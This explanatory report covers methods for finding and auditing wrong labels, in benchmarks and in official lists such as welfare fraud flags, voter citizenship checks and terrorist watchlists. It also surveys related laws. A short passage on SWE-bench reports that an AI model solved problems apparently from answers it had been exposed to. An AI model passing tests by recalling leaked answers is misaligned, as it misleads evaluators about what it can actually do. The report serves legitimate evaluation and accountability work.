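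The city went back to relying on its caseworkers. Its own analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

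## How machine-learning researchers trace and check labels

Anyone can download a public image dataset and check each label against its picture, but nobody outside the agency that keeps a watchlist can check its entries this way. Machine-learning researchers have used public datasets to measure how often labels are wrong, trace where they came from and test ways of finding the bad ones. Their methods work best on scattered mistakes and can fail when everyone who labels a case relies on the same bad evidence, which is a particular danger with official designations.

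### Finding suspect labels

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examines ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio for label errors. People could not check every example, so the researchers first picked out suspect labels using confident learning, a method described in *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019).

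Suppose a welfare office applied the method to its old claims. It would split the claims into four parts, train a classifier on three, and use it to estimate the probability that each claim in the fourth is labelled "fraud". It would repeat this until every claim had an estimate from a classifier that was not trained on it. The office would then set a threshold for each label, equal to the average estimated probability of that label among the claims that carry it.

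Suppose the threshold is 0.6 for "fraud" and 0.9 for "not fraud". A claim labelled "not fraud" is suspect if the classifier gives "fraud" a probability of 0.7. A claim labelled "fraud" is not suspect if the classifier gives "not fraud" a probability of 0.85, because the classifier is usually more confident than that about honest claims.

Researchers can use the number of suspects in each direction to estimate how many labels are wrong, then have people check the most doubtful ones. In the 2021 study, five online workers reviewed each suspect they were given. The researchers counted it as an error unless at least three of the five agreed with the original label. On average, about half of the suspects were errors. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten test sets, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of sketches.

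These are minimum figures because the method misses some errors. For ImageNet, a large collection of photos, the study first reported an error rate of 6%. Experts then reviewed 1,000 photos that the method had not flagged and judged 16% of those labels wrong, which would put the total closer to 20%. In more than half of these additional errors, two labels applied to the photo, so the original label was incomplete rather than false.

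Correcting the labels left the overall ranking of 34 image classifiers largely unchanged, but almost reversed their ranking on the mislabelled photos alone. On those photos, NASNet, a large model, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The researchers suggest that larger models had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes.

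Part of the reversal may come from how the photos were selected. The researchers used a ResNet-50 model to find photos that might be mislabeled, and this comparison included only those whose corrected label people could agree on, which was usually the label the model had suggested. ResNet-50 rose to second place, as would be expected since it had helped select the photos.

Confident learning also assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on a case's true category. Under this assumption, labellers may confuse tigers with cheetahs more often than with CD players, but every tiger must be equally likely to be mistaken for a cheetah. Official labels can easily violate this assumption. An innocent man who has travelled to Yemen probably runs a higher risk of being listed than one who has stayed at home.

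Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, tested what happens when labelling errors follow a pattern. In a dataset with ten categories of image, they made about 20% of the labels wrong at random. Confident learning then rated a wrong label as more suspicious than a right one 99.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they instead gave a similar share of images the label of one particular category, such as "automobile" for trucks, this fell to 91.9%. In a dataset with 100 categories, confident learning scored 96.7% when 60% of labels were wrong at random, but only 69.1% when 40% were wrong in a pattern.

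Their own method, which examines how training on each example again would change the network, scored 93.5% in the hardest of these patterned tests. But most labels in each category were still right, so the method had correct examples to compare the wrong ones with. If a welfare office labels every claim with a lost income report as fraud, there are no correctly labelled claims of that kind to compare with, and the wrong labels look normal.

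The same experiments show why an agency should not rely on its finished classifier to check the classifier's training labels. After models had trained long enough on datasets with about 40% wrong labels, their predictions disagreed with at most 1% of the wrong labels.

### When the answer key is wrong

Reference labels can be wrong even after several experts have approved them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. An AI model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix, and automated tests, which serve as the reference labels, decide whether the fix is right. Three software developers had reviewed each problem, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* put the remaining error rate at 5–10%.

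OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In one problem, the tests require a function named "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails.

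The 59.4% applies only to problems the model had struggled with. The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the whole benchmark, already more than Epoch AI's estimate, and OpenAI did not audit 362 of the benchmark's problems. An audit of failures is also poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong answers. The FDA raises the same difficulty about re-examining only the cases where a classifier and its labels disagree.

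OpenAI also dropped the benchmark because a system that matches a faulty answer key may already have been exposed to the answers. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one case, the model's reasoning contained information about the released software, including a detail that the tests required but the description left out.

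OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by researchers found 200 broken tasks among 731 (27%), while software engineers found 249 (34%). This time, the reviewers also found tests that let incomplete fixes pass. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired some of the tasks and discarded 89.

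Multiple-choice questions can have the same problem. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) reports an audit of 1,682 programming questions in which 43% did not have exactly one correct answer that matched the key. In one question, options A and C were identical, but the key accepted only A.

### Where the labels came from

An auditor can find a wrong label by looking at a picture, but needs a record of how people made the dataset to explain how the label got there. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and her colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like those that accompany electronic components. The datasheet states why someone created the data, who collected and labelled it, what they removed, whether the people described in it were notified, and whether there is a list of known errors.

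Many datasets lack basic documentation. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers that traces the origins of AI training data, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. It found that popular hosting sites omitted licences more than 70% of the time and that their licence information had error rates above 50%. Licences govern who may use the data, so even a perfect record of them would reveal little about whether the labels are correct.

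Huang and Yang (2026), in *SoK*, looked more directly at where labels come from in 14 benchmarks for classifying encrypted internet traffic. In this task, a program guesses, without reading a connection's contents, which app or website produced it. They recorded ten fields for each benchmark, including the evidence behind the labels, the unit that evidence applied to, and how the builders had extended the label from that unit to each example.

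In six benchmarks, items got their labels from the larger unit they belonged to. If a browser visited a news site, for example, every connection made during the visit could get the news site's label, including a connection to an advertising company. Gang lists do something similar when they count a person's contacts with listed people as grounds for listing that person.

Huang and Yang labelled the same 123,000 connections in two ways, by the site the browser intended to visit and by the server it connected to. They then counted connections that looked identical in the data but had different labels, since no classifier limited to those data could get all of them right. Among connections to servers other than the intended site, 11.4% had such conflicts when labelled by intended site and 0.5% when labelled by server. Because the traffic was the same, the difference came from the labelling method.

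None of the builders of the 14 benchmarks disclosed how many connections they had captured before filtering, so nobody can work out what share they discarded. Huang and Yang collected their own traffic and kept every connection to see how much filtering could matter. Only 25% of the connections carried a server name, which some builders require for inclusion. The figure rose to 78% among established connections that carried data. A filter that requires a name could therefore discard 75% or 22% of connections, depending on what counts as a connection, and a later user cannot tell which without the original count.

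The study also found that in 8 of the 23 combinations of dataset and purpose it checked, the label described something different from what later papers claimed to predict. For example, one dataset's labels named servers, but some papers treated them as app labels and others as website labels.

A good provenance audit should also report what it could not check. *What the Window Does Not Contain* (Alam, 2026) examined 470 questions about financial documents, each with a quotation that was supposed to support the answer. The audit confirmed the quotation for 416 questions, found it missing for 5 and could not check 49. The failure rate would be 1% if the 49 unchecked quotations were counted as confirmed and 11% if they were counted as missing.

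He also found 17 questions for which the human who wrote the answer had read the whole document, but the AI model received an excerpt without the evidence for that answer. A classifier trained on a watchlist could also lack the evidence behind its labels if it received travel records but not the informant's report that led to the listing.

### Estimating error rates without knowing the truth

If several people label the same cases, a researcher can sometimes estimate how often each person is wrong without knowing any of the right answers. The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the classic method, designed to deal with errors in patients' records, in 1979.

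A simplified version shows why this is possible. Suppose three readers, A, B and C, answer yes or no to the same questions, and each is equally accurate whether the truth is yes or no. If A is right with probability *a* and B with probability *b*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

which can be rearranged as

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of the cases, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The left-hand side is then 0.48 for the first pair, 0.32 for the second and 0.24 for the third. Multiplying the two values that involve A and dividing by the one that does not gives

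(2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

so 2a − 1 is 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time, assuming that the readers do better than guessing. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

Dawid and Skene's full model allows more than two answers and gives each reader a separate error rate for each true answer, since a radiologist may miss many tumours but rarely see one that is not there. The computer starts with a rough guess at the truth, such as the majority vote. It compares each reader with this guess to estimate their error rates and how common each answer is. It then uses those estimates to improve the guess, giving more weight to better readers:

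P(truth is k) ∝ p_k × π_A(k) × π_B(k) × π_C(k)

Here p_k is the share of cases whose true answer is k, and π_A(k) is the chance that reader A would give the answer they did if the true answer were k. The computer repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose A says yes while B and C say no, and that yes and no are equally common overall. A majority vote gives no. With the accuracies above, the model gives yes a 49% probability, because A's answer counts almost as much as the other two combined.

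The method depends on the assumption that readers make their mistakes independently once the true answer is fixed. That assumption fails if, for example, three analysts decide whether a man belongs to a militant group by reading the same informant's report. If the report is wrong in 30% of cases, and each analyst follows it 95% of the time and departs from it at random in the other 5%, any two analysts agree on 90.5% of cases. The method would then estimate each analyst's accuracy at 95%, when it is actually 68%.

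Adding a hundred more analysts who read the same report would leave the estimate at 95%. Alam avoided a similar problem by having a human write the answers to the financial questions. If an AI model had written them, it could have made the same mistakes as the models under test, and those mistakes would have been scored as correct.

### Choosing which labels to review

An auditor can review fewer labels by stopping as soon as the estimate is precise enough, but an ordinary 95% confidence interval is designed for a sample size fixed in advance. If the auditor recalculates the interval after every review and stops when it looks good, it will miss the true value more than 5% of the time. A *confidence sequence* corrects for this with a series of wider intervals, designed so that, with the stated probability, all of them contain the true value.

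In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) built an auditing method called ATLAS around the idea that some labelling errors matter more than others. They focused on programmes that pay landowners for wildlife, where a computer may identify the animals in photos and payments can depend on how diverse they appear to be. Labelling a cow as a lion matters more here than confusing two common antelopes. In their data from Kenya, the submitted labels gave a diversity score of 8.16, which fell to 4.94 after experts corrected them.

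ATLAS groups records that have the same label, and sometimes the same camera location. It predicts how often the labels in each group are wrong and favours large, uncertain groups when choosing records to review. Suppose an auditor wants to estimate the overall error rate for 9,000 photos labelled "cattle", with a predicted error rate of 1%, and 1,000 labelled "lion", with a predicted error rate of 50%. Photos labelled "lion" would make up 10% of the reviews if the auditor picked at random, but 36% under ATLAS's main rule. The method also includes some random selection so that no group is left out.

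An expert then reviews a random photo from the chosen group. Because ATLAS has picked lions more often than their share of the photos, it gives each unexpected finding among them less weight. In this example, the weight is 0.28 for lions and 1.4 for cattle. ATLAS uses the result to improve its predictions for the next review.

ATLAS determines when to stop by simulating bets against every possible value of the overall error rate. If a value is correct, the bets against it are fair and unlikely to win much money. ATLAS rules out a value once the bets against it have multiplied the starting money about 44 times, and it stops when the remaining values are close together.

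The researchers ran the method 100 times on 33,403 wildlife labels that experts had already checked. They aimed to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points at 95.5% confidence.

| Method | Median number of expert reviews |
|---|---|
| Earlier confidence sequence, random selection | 4,021 |
| ATLAS, random selection | 814 |
| ATLAS, favouring large and uncertain groups | 603 |

Most of the saving came from ATLAS's better predictions and statistics rather than from its choice of photos. To estimate the diversity score, Lin and colleagues also tried a version that relies on modelling assumptions and needed only 250 reviews. Its interval contained the true score when the audit stopped in 96 of 100 runs. But it contained the true score at every check along the way in only 71 runs, so someone who stopped at a different point could more easily have been misled.

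ATLAS treats the experts' answers as the truth. Experts can disagree even about photos. When they reviewed ImageNet labels for Northcutt and colleagues, they initially agreed on only 77% of the images, despite spending about a minute on each. If the officials who reviewed a watchlist had also compiled it, ATLAS's estimate could be very precise but would measure only how often they agreed with their own earlier decisions.

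### Checking decisions as a system makes them

A related method selects which of an AI system's new decisions a human should review. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) starts with a confidence score for each decision. A human reviews every decision that scores below a threshold, plus a small random share of the others.

The threshold changes as the human finds errors. Suppose the operator is willing to let 10% of the system's errors go unreviewed and spot-checks 5% of its confident decisions. An error found in a spot check raises the threshold 170 times as much as an error found in routine review lowers it, because each spot-check error probably represents about 20 confident errors, most of which nobody saw. If the system makes 200 errors in 1,000 decisions, the target is for about 20 of them to go unreviewed.

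This works even if the confidence scores are poor, although the human then has more to review. But the guarantee gets tighter as the system makes more errors. With these settings and a typical threshold step of 0.01, the share that gets through should be within 1.2 percentage points of the target after 10,000 errors. After only 100 errors, the guarantee is too loose to be useful.

Gibbs and colleagues also assume that the human always spots and corrects an error. This assumption is reasonable if the human can look up the answer. But an official who sees only the report that led to the system's error may approve that error, and the threshold will then stay too low.

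### When there may be no single right answer

Some disagreements remain after careful review. In Alam's audit, all or nearly all of the AI models contradicted the human answer to seven questions. He reread the documents, concluded that each question allowed both readings, and dropped all seven.

Official categories can be just as ambiguous. Two conscientious reviewers may read the same file and disagree about whether it creates a reasonable suspicion, or whether spending time with gang members makes a teenager an associate. A single label then hides the disagreement, and the measured error rate depends on whose reading the auditor treats as correct.

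One answer is to keep the disagreement in the data. The image dataset CIFAR-10H, which Li and colleagues used in their tests, stores labels from about 51 people for each picture. An agency could similarly record that three of five reviewers thought a file met the standard. A classifier could learn to predict that split, and an overseer could score the classifier separately on unanimous and disputed cases. If it did well only on the unanimous cases, the agency would know that its outputs on disputed cases needed the most human attention.

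When three out of five people vote that someone is dangerous, the votes show how the five applied a standard to the evidence they had. They do not mean there is a 60% chance that the person is dangerous, since all five might have voted yes based on a false report. The agency also still has to make a yes-or-no decision on letting the person board a plane.

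## Designing an audit for labels that cannot be published

An agency can keep its list secret and still tell the public how often its entries fail review, if outsiders with access to the files check a random sample. What they can measure depends on the label. Officials can look up whether a voter is a citizen, and a welfare office can decide an old claim again with new evidence. With most watchlist entries, a reviewer can only judge whether the evidence in the file justified the listing.

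### Looking up the truth: citizenship checks on voter rolls

In 2025, the Department of Homeland Security expanded a tool called SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) so that states could search their whole voter rolls for noncitizens. SAVE matches records and uses no trained model, but like a classifier, it attaches a label, "potential noncitizen", to some of the people on a list. According to Campaign Legal Center's *What Is the SAVE System?*, it checks Social Security data first, then other federal records if those data suggest that the voter was born abroad.

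Texas screened more than 18 million voters and flagged 2,724. Counties then asked people for proof of citizenship, and some counties checked the passport copies the state keeps from people who register to vote while getting a driver's license. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune (2026) gathered counts from counties in Texas and Missouri. *Texas officials announce charges, investigations related to noncitizen voting* (Contreras, 2026) gives a later total for all of Texas.

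| Place | Voters flagged | Confirmed as citizens or taken off the list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 | 81% |
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | 41 | 55% |
| Moore County, Texas | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Denton County, Texas | 84 | 12 | 14% |
| Travis County, Texas | 97 | 11 | 11% |
| All of Texas, by September 2026 | 2,724 | 578 | 21% |

Many of the mistakes arose because immigrants often get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and the Social Security records may never show the change. Missouri's lists shrank after Homeland Security gained access to passport data, which are more current.

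The Texas figures are minimums. In Denton County, 12 people proved that they were citizens and 14 had stated on their registration forms that they were not. The other 58 were unresolved, so the share of citizens could be anywhere from 14% to 83%. An early survey of 97 Texas counties put the share of citizens at just over 5%. Seven months later the statewide figure was 21%, probably because officials had checked more people by then.

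*After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (News From The States, 2026) reports that the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, studied four jurisdictions with detailed data and found that 22% of the people flagged were citizens. Flagged citizens are a tiny share of all voters. The 578 in Texas were among more than 18 million voters the state checked.

Nissenbaum (2026) reports in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* that the think tank concluded SAVE performs poorly as "the sole arbiter" of citizenship but is useful as an initial screen. Missouri went beyond screening when it told counties to temporarily block flagged voters from voting before anyone had checked them. In Texas, some counties removed voters who did not answer a letter. Contreras (2026) reports in *Texas finds some registered voters wrongly flagged as noncitizens* that the state later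 told counties to reinstate anyone who had already shown proof of citizenship at the driver's license office.

Texas did not at first check its license records because the license agency itself uses SAVE, so officials expected little difference, according to Votebeat's *Texas is cross-referencing its list of potential noncitizen voters* (2026). Their worry about independence was reasonable, but the agency also had the passport copies. License records can be wrong too, as the Texas secretary of state warned in a letter that Votebeat (2026) describes. An auditor should therefore look for the original document instead of comparing databases.

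A federal judge blocked the expanded tool in June 2026, but in September the Supreme Court temporarily let states resume using it (Swenson, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped federal voter eligibility database*). Before the November midterms, the Justice Department sent California a separate list of 20,930 alleged noncitizens and demanded that officials set their ballots aside. Two data scientists on the plaintiffs' side in a lawsuit over the list could not find 8,880 of the names, or 42%, in the state's current voter file, according to ABC News' *More than 40% of names on DOJ list of alleged noncitizens* (2026). They confirmed at least 22 people on the list were citizens and thought thousands more might be.

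Some people on the list appear to have been born in the United States, so outdated naturalization records cannot explain every mistake (Parks and Joffe-Block 2026, *Some on DOJ's 20,000 "likely" noncitizen list in Calif*). Kenneth Kao, a Justice Department lawyer, conceded to a judge that it was a "fair statement" that such lists had a high error rate (Talking Points Memo, *Judge Forces DOJ Lawyer to Admit*). At an October 31 hearing before Judge Tanya Chutkan, another government lawyer said she could not disagree that the government had made mistakes (Hutzler 2026, *Federal judge questions DOJ voter ‘purge’ targeting minorities right before election*). Chutkan then barred the government from sharing more lists or directing states to act on those they already had (Knutson 2026, *In victory for voters, judge orders Trump administration to stop challenging votes*).

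These concessions came quickly because anyone with a voter file and a few birth certificates could test the lists. But the checks covered only people the government had flagged, so they give no estimate of how many noncitizens SAVE missed.

### Deciding the case again

A welfare office can audit its fraud labels by deciding cases again, since no database records whether a claimant meant to hide income three years ago. It can draw claims at random from those labelled "fraud" and those labelled "not fraud", remove the first decision from each file, and give the file to two reviewers who work separately. Claimants can take part in the audit, because the reviewers can ask them for bank statements or an explanation.

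The reviewers will also make mistakes. Let *r* be the true share of wrong labels, *s* the share of wrong labels that the reviewers catch, and *f* the share of right labels that they mistakenly reject. The audit will then report

measured error rate = r × s + (1 − r) × f

If 20% of labels are wrong, and the reviewers catch 90% of those and reject 5% of the right ones, the audit reports 22%, which is close. But if only 2% of labels are wrong, the same reviewers report 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. The office can estimate *s* and *f* by slipping in claims that payroll records have since settled, then solve for *r*:

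r = (measured error rate − f) / (s − f)

This correction is harder to make for a watchlist because few files ever get a definite answer. The auditor could prepare test files, for example by taking a strong case and removing the report it depends on, but reviewers may notice that something is missing.

### A protocol for secret evidence

To audit a watchlist, the auditor first takes a copy of the list on a fixed date. She merges duplicate records so that each person appears once, then makes separate groups for people listed under the ordinary standard, people listed under an exception, No Fly entries and US persons. She draws a random sample from each group, because a single draw of 400 people from a list of 1.1 million would include only about two of the 6,000 US persons.

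She also draws files of people whom agencies considered but did not list, such as the subjects of rejected nominations and of investigations that ended without a nomination. Otherwise the audit could find only wrongful listings, and an agency could improve its score by listing fewer people, even if it left off dangerous ones.

The unlisted files also make a blind review possible, since hiding the original decision would be pointless if every file came from the list. The auditor's staff mix the listed and unlisted files, remove nomination forms and records of airport stops, and ask reviewers to report anything that still reveals the decision. The auditor can then check whether the results differ for the files that reviewers reported.

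The reviewers need security clearances, but they should not work for the agency that nominated the person or for the one that keeps the list. Two of them read each file separately, and a third settles disagreements. The auditor records how often the first two disagree, because a standard that trained reviewers cannot apply consistently is itself a problem.

They answer four questions about each person:

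| Question | Example of a failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: is the evidence about this person? | The report concerns a man with a similar name | Remove the entry or attach it to the right person |
| Facts: does the original evidence support the entry? | The entry mentions weapons training, but the report mentions only a trip | Correct the entry and judge it again |
| Standard: do the correct facts justify this type of entry? | The only ground for an ordinary entry is a cousin's membership of a group | Remove or reclassify the entry |
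| Currency: do the grounds still hold? | The informant withdrew the accusation last year | Remove the entry and record why |

Keeping the answers separate distinguishes a misspelled name from a baseless accusation, which could count as the same kind of error in a single total like the 38% from the 2007 watchlist audit. An entry that was justified in 2015 but baseless by 2026 also needs a different correction from one that was always baseless. A classifier's builders may want to keep the first as a historical example, with dates, but they should delete the second.

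Before judging the facts, the reviewers trace each item to its original source. Suppose a file contains an FBI memo, an embassy cable, an analyst's assessment, a foreign government's warning and a travel record. The first four may all rest on one phone call from one informant. The reviewers would then have only two sources, the informant and the travel record. For each source, they should note who observed what, when, and how that person knew it.

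Sometimes reviewers cannot find a label's origin, for instance because a foreign government will not name its informant. They should then answer "cannot determine" instead of giving the agency the benefit of the doubt. If 80 of 400 entries are unsupported, 280 are supported and 40 are undetermined, the auditor should publish the unsupported share as a range of 20% to 30%.

Even with tracing, reviewers depend on the same files as the original analysts. If an informant lied convincingly, every reviewer could decide in good faith that the evidence was sufficient. The auditor can learn more by having investigators look for evidence outside the file in a random subset of cases. They could check the informant's dates against airline records and ask how accurate his earlier tips had been.

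These investigations are slow, and 40 of them would leave a margin of about 12 percentage points around a 20% error rate. They would still roughly indicate how often a file that looks convincing contains false evidence. The auditor should describe the main result as the share of entries with insufficient evidence, not the share of listed people who are innocent.

### How many files to review

For a random sample of *n* people of whom a share *p* have unsupported entries, the usual 95% margin of error is

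margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 400 people and a 20% rate, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.16/400), or about 4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 16% and 24%. Halving the margin takes four times as many files, so a margin of 2 points would need about 1,600. The size of the list hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample, so 400 files estimate the rate nearly as precisely for a list of a million people as for one of 20,000.

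The formula is an approximation, and an auditor who expects a legal challenge may want a stronger guarantee. On wildlife labels, Lin and colleagues found that an interval of this type needed 1,481 reviews to reach a margin of 2 points, while a more cautious bound needed 4,154. The 1,481 figure also depends on the auditor already knowing how much the labels vary.

A small sample with no errors can be misleading. In 2007, the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General checked 15 No Fly records and found no mistakes. If the true error rate were *p*, a random sample of 15 would contain no errors with probability (1 − p)^15. This equals 5% when *p* is about 18%, so finding no errors in 15 records is compatible with an error rate of up to about 18%. The auditors also had not picked these records at random. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of entries are wrong, an auditor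 would need 299 randomly chosen files with no errors.

When the auditor samples some groups more heavily than others, she has to weight the results. Here is a hypothetical audit in which she reviews every US person:

| Type of entry | People on the list | Files reviewed | Unsupported entries | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary standard, not a US person | 900,000 | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Exception, not a US person | 194,000 | 400 | 40 | 10% |
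| US person | 6,000 | 6,000 | 900 | 15% |

Multiplying each group's rate by its size gives about 200,300 unsupported entries, or 18% of the list, with a margin of about 3 points. Adding up the files gives a lower figure, 1,020 out of 6,800 or 15%, because most of those files belong to US persons, who make up about half a percent of the list.

The sample of unlisted people works the same way. If agencies considered 10,000 people and left them off the list, and 8 of 400 sampled files met the standard, then about 200 of the 10,000 probably should have been listed under the rules. The 95% range is wide, from about 90 to 390. The estimate also leaves out dangerous people no agency has heard of.

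Staff time is a serious objection to reviewing everybody, but a weaker one to sampling. Suppose each reviewer needs a full day per file. Reviewing 400 files twice would take 800 working days, or fewer than four reviewers for a year. Reviewing all 6,000 US persons twice would take 12,000 days, or about 55 reviewers for a year. That is a lot of cleared staff, but it is reasonable to expect a government that bars some of these people from flying to read each file once. A complete review would also correct any mistakes found in files that a sample would leave out.

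The auditor can publish the rates, the number of files in each group and the number that reviewers could not judge, without publishing names. The Inspector General did much the same for 216 FBI terrorism cases in 2009. Some breakdowns may need to stay secret, because a suspect might learn something useful from the results for one kind of surveillance or for a type of entry that covered only a dozen people. The auditor can combine small groups in the public version and give the full results to a court or a congressional committee.

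### Letting the listed person take part

The audit still lacks evidence that only the listed person has. He may know that his trip to Yemen was for a wedding or that his accuser owes him money. But telling him that his file is in the sample could reveal that he is on the list.

Agencies could get some of this evidence by sending everyone who complains about travel trouble the same questionnaire about trips, jobs, contacts and possible confusion with somebody else. Because listed and unlisted people would get the same questions, the form wouldn't reveal whether someone is listed. Reviewers would then have an explanation on file for at least some entries.

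People can respond more precisely if they receive a summary of the case against them. The US government already gives unclassified summaries to some people on the No Fly list, but these can be as short as the single sentence about Yemen in *Kashem*. A useful summary would include the place, approximate date and alleged conduct, even if it left out the source. If the government cannot disclose that much, someone else needs to test the evidence on the person's behalf.

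One option is to let a lawyer with a security clearance read the evidence, as lawyers for Guantánamo detainees have done. When Judge Anna Brown ruled against the old No Fly List procedures in 2014, she mentioned both summaries and cleared counsel as possible remedies, but the government's new system included only summaries. A cleared lawyer can spot a contradiction between two reports, but usually cannot ask the client about them.

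Britain uses special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who represent a person's interests in closed hearings without being that person's own lawyer. They can talk to the person before reading the secret evidence, but generally need permission to do so afterwards. They can argue that the evidence is weak and press the government to disclose more.

Assessments of how well the system works differ. In 2004, England's Court of Appeal upheld a ruling in favour of M, a Libyan detainee, and treated the case as evidence that special advocates could help detainees get justice. Three years later, after hearing from special advocates, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found it hard not to call the process "Kafkaesque". It recommended giving people the gist of the secret case and relaxing the ban on contact. Both assessments could be right, since an advocate can sometimes defeat a case that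 is weak on paper but can do little when the only good answer is a fact known to the client.

An audit could measure the effect of advocates by assigning one to a random half of the 400 files, with instructions to argue against the listing, and comparing the results. If reviewers found 20% of entries unsupported without an advocate and 30% with one, the 10-point difference would have a margin of error of about 8 points, so it would probably be real. The difference alone would not show which reviewers were right, since advocates may also persuade reviewers that justified entries are unsupported. Including prepared files with known defects would help show which reviewers were more accurate.

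### Proving that nobody changed the list

An agency that knows an audit is coming could alter its files first. A *cryptographic commitment* makes this easier to detect. The agency runs its list through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters, then publishes the string and keeps the list private. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string.

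It also has to add a long secret random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider could hash a neighbour's name and birth date and check whether the result matched.

Hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on, produces a Merkle tree, with one string at the top for the whole list. With 1.1 million entries, the tree has 21 levels, so the agency can prove that an entry was on the list by showing an auditor that entry, its random number and 21 other strings, without showing the rest of the list.

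The agency must commit to the list and the evidence files before anyone chooses the sample, for example by drawing numbers in public. If an official later adds a report to one of the chosen files, the file will no longer match the published string. Regular commitments and a log of every change would also let an auditor check whether an official backdated an entry.

The commitment can prove that nobody secretly altered the records after a certain date, but not that the entries are right, because the agency can hash false accusations too. It also cannot show that airports use the list the agency committed to, or that the agency put all the relevant evidence in the files. To check the list, the auditor can take names from the screening systems and ask the agency to prove that each was in the committed list. To check for missing evidence, she needs access to other agencies' files.

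### What H.R. 4971 would require

The *Terrorist Watchlist Data Accuracy and Transparency Act* (H.R. 4971), which Representative Bennie Thompson of Mississippi introduced in August 2025, includes part of this protocol. The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to check each new nomination for errors before sending it on, review all its nominations of US persons every year, and run random audits every month.

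The annual and monthly reviews would check whether the information in a nomination is free from error and whether the nomination still meets the watchlisting criteria, which is better than checking only names and dates. If a nomination failed, the department would have 24 hours to tell the Threat Screening Center and the National Counterterrorism Center, and to ask for a correction or removal if appropriate. If nothing had happened after 30 days, it would have to raise the matter with the head of the FBI or the counterterrorism center.

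But the bill covers only Homeland Security's own nominations, not the FBI's. The department's intelligence office would run the audits, with no outside reviewers and no requirement to hide the original decision. The bill also gives the listed person no role and does not require a sample of people whom the department decided not to nominate. The bill is also unclear about the random audits, because it sets no sample size and describes them as a periodic review of "all Department nominations".

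The department would have to tell Congress each year how many identities it had referred for correction or removal, but not how many it had reviewed. Fifty referrals would mean an error rate of 50% if it had audited 100 nominations, but 0.5% if it had audited 10,000. Congress could fix this by requiring the department to report the number reviewed and the result for each type of entry. It could also assign the random audits to the department's inspector general, who already has staff with security clearances.

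## What European and US rules require of training labels

The European Union's AI Act and the US government's rules for its own agencies both require some record of the data behind high-risk AI systems, but neither requires anyone to prove that the labels in those data are right. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the main EU duties to December 2027 at the earliest. European judges have demanded more than either set of rules, but mainly for people who know they have been labelled and go to court.

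### What the AI Act asks about data

The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists the uses that qualify. In policing, they include assessing a person's risk of offending or becoming a victim. In migration, they include assessing the security risk posed by someone who wants to enter a member state. In public benefits, they include evaluating eligibility and helping to grant, reduce or reclaim payments.

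A program that only forecasts where crime will happen would probably fall outside the list, which concerns risks to and from people. Welfare models used to select people for investigation are a harder case, since a city could argue that the investigator, not the model, evaluates eligibility. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* treats a score that sends a traveller to further border checks as high-risk, even if a human makes the final assessment. By the same reasoning, Rotterdam's model would also be high-risk.

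*Article 10*, the European Commission's official copy of the amended text, sets out duties for training and testing data. These duties therefore cover both training labels and reference labels.

| What developers must address | What this could mean for a watchlist label |
|---|---|
| Where the data came from and their original purpose | Which agency made the list, and for what |
| Labelling, cleaning and updating | How the developers handled duplicates and removed entries |
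| What the data "are supposed to measure and represent" | Whether being listed stands for being dangerous |
| Bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs | Whether airport stops produce new entries |
| Gaps and shortcomings | Whether the developers could see the evidence |

This is a good list, and most of the agencies described so far would have struggled to complete it. But Article 10 requires data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible". The Commission's plain-language summary, which isn't legally binding, omits that qualification and says the data must be free of errors.

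Developers must also prepare a technical file. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV*, it covers where the training data came from, how the developers selected them, the labelling procedures, and signed and dated test reports. It must also give the system's accuracy for the groups an agency will use it on. A developer could complete the file without reading the evidence for any label, and could calculate every accuracy figure against wrong labels.

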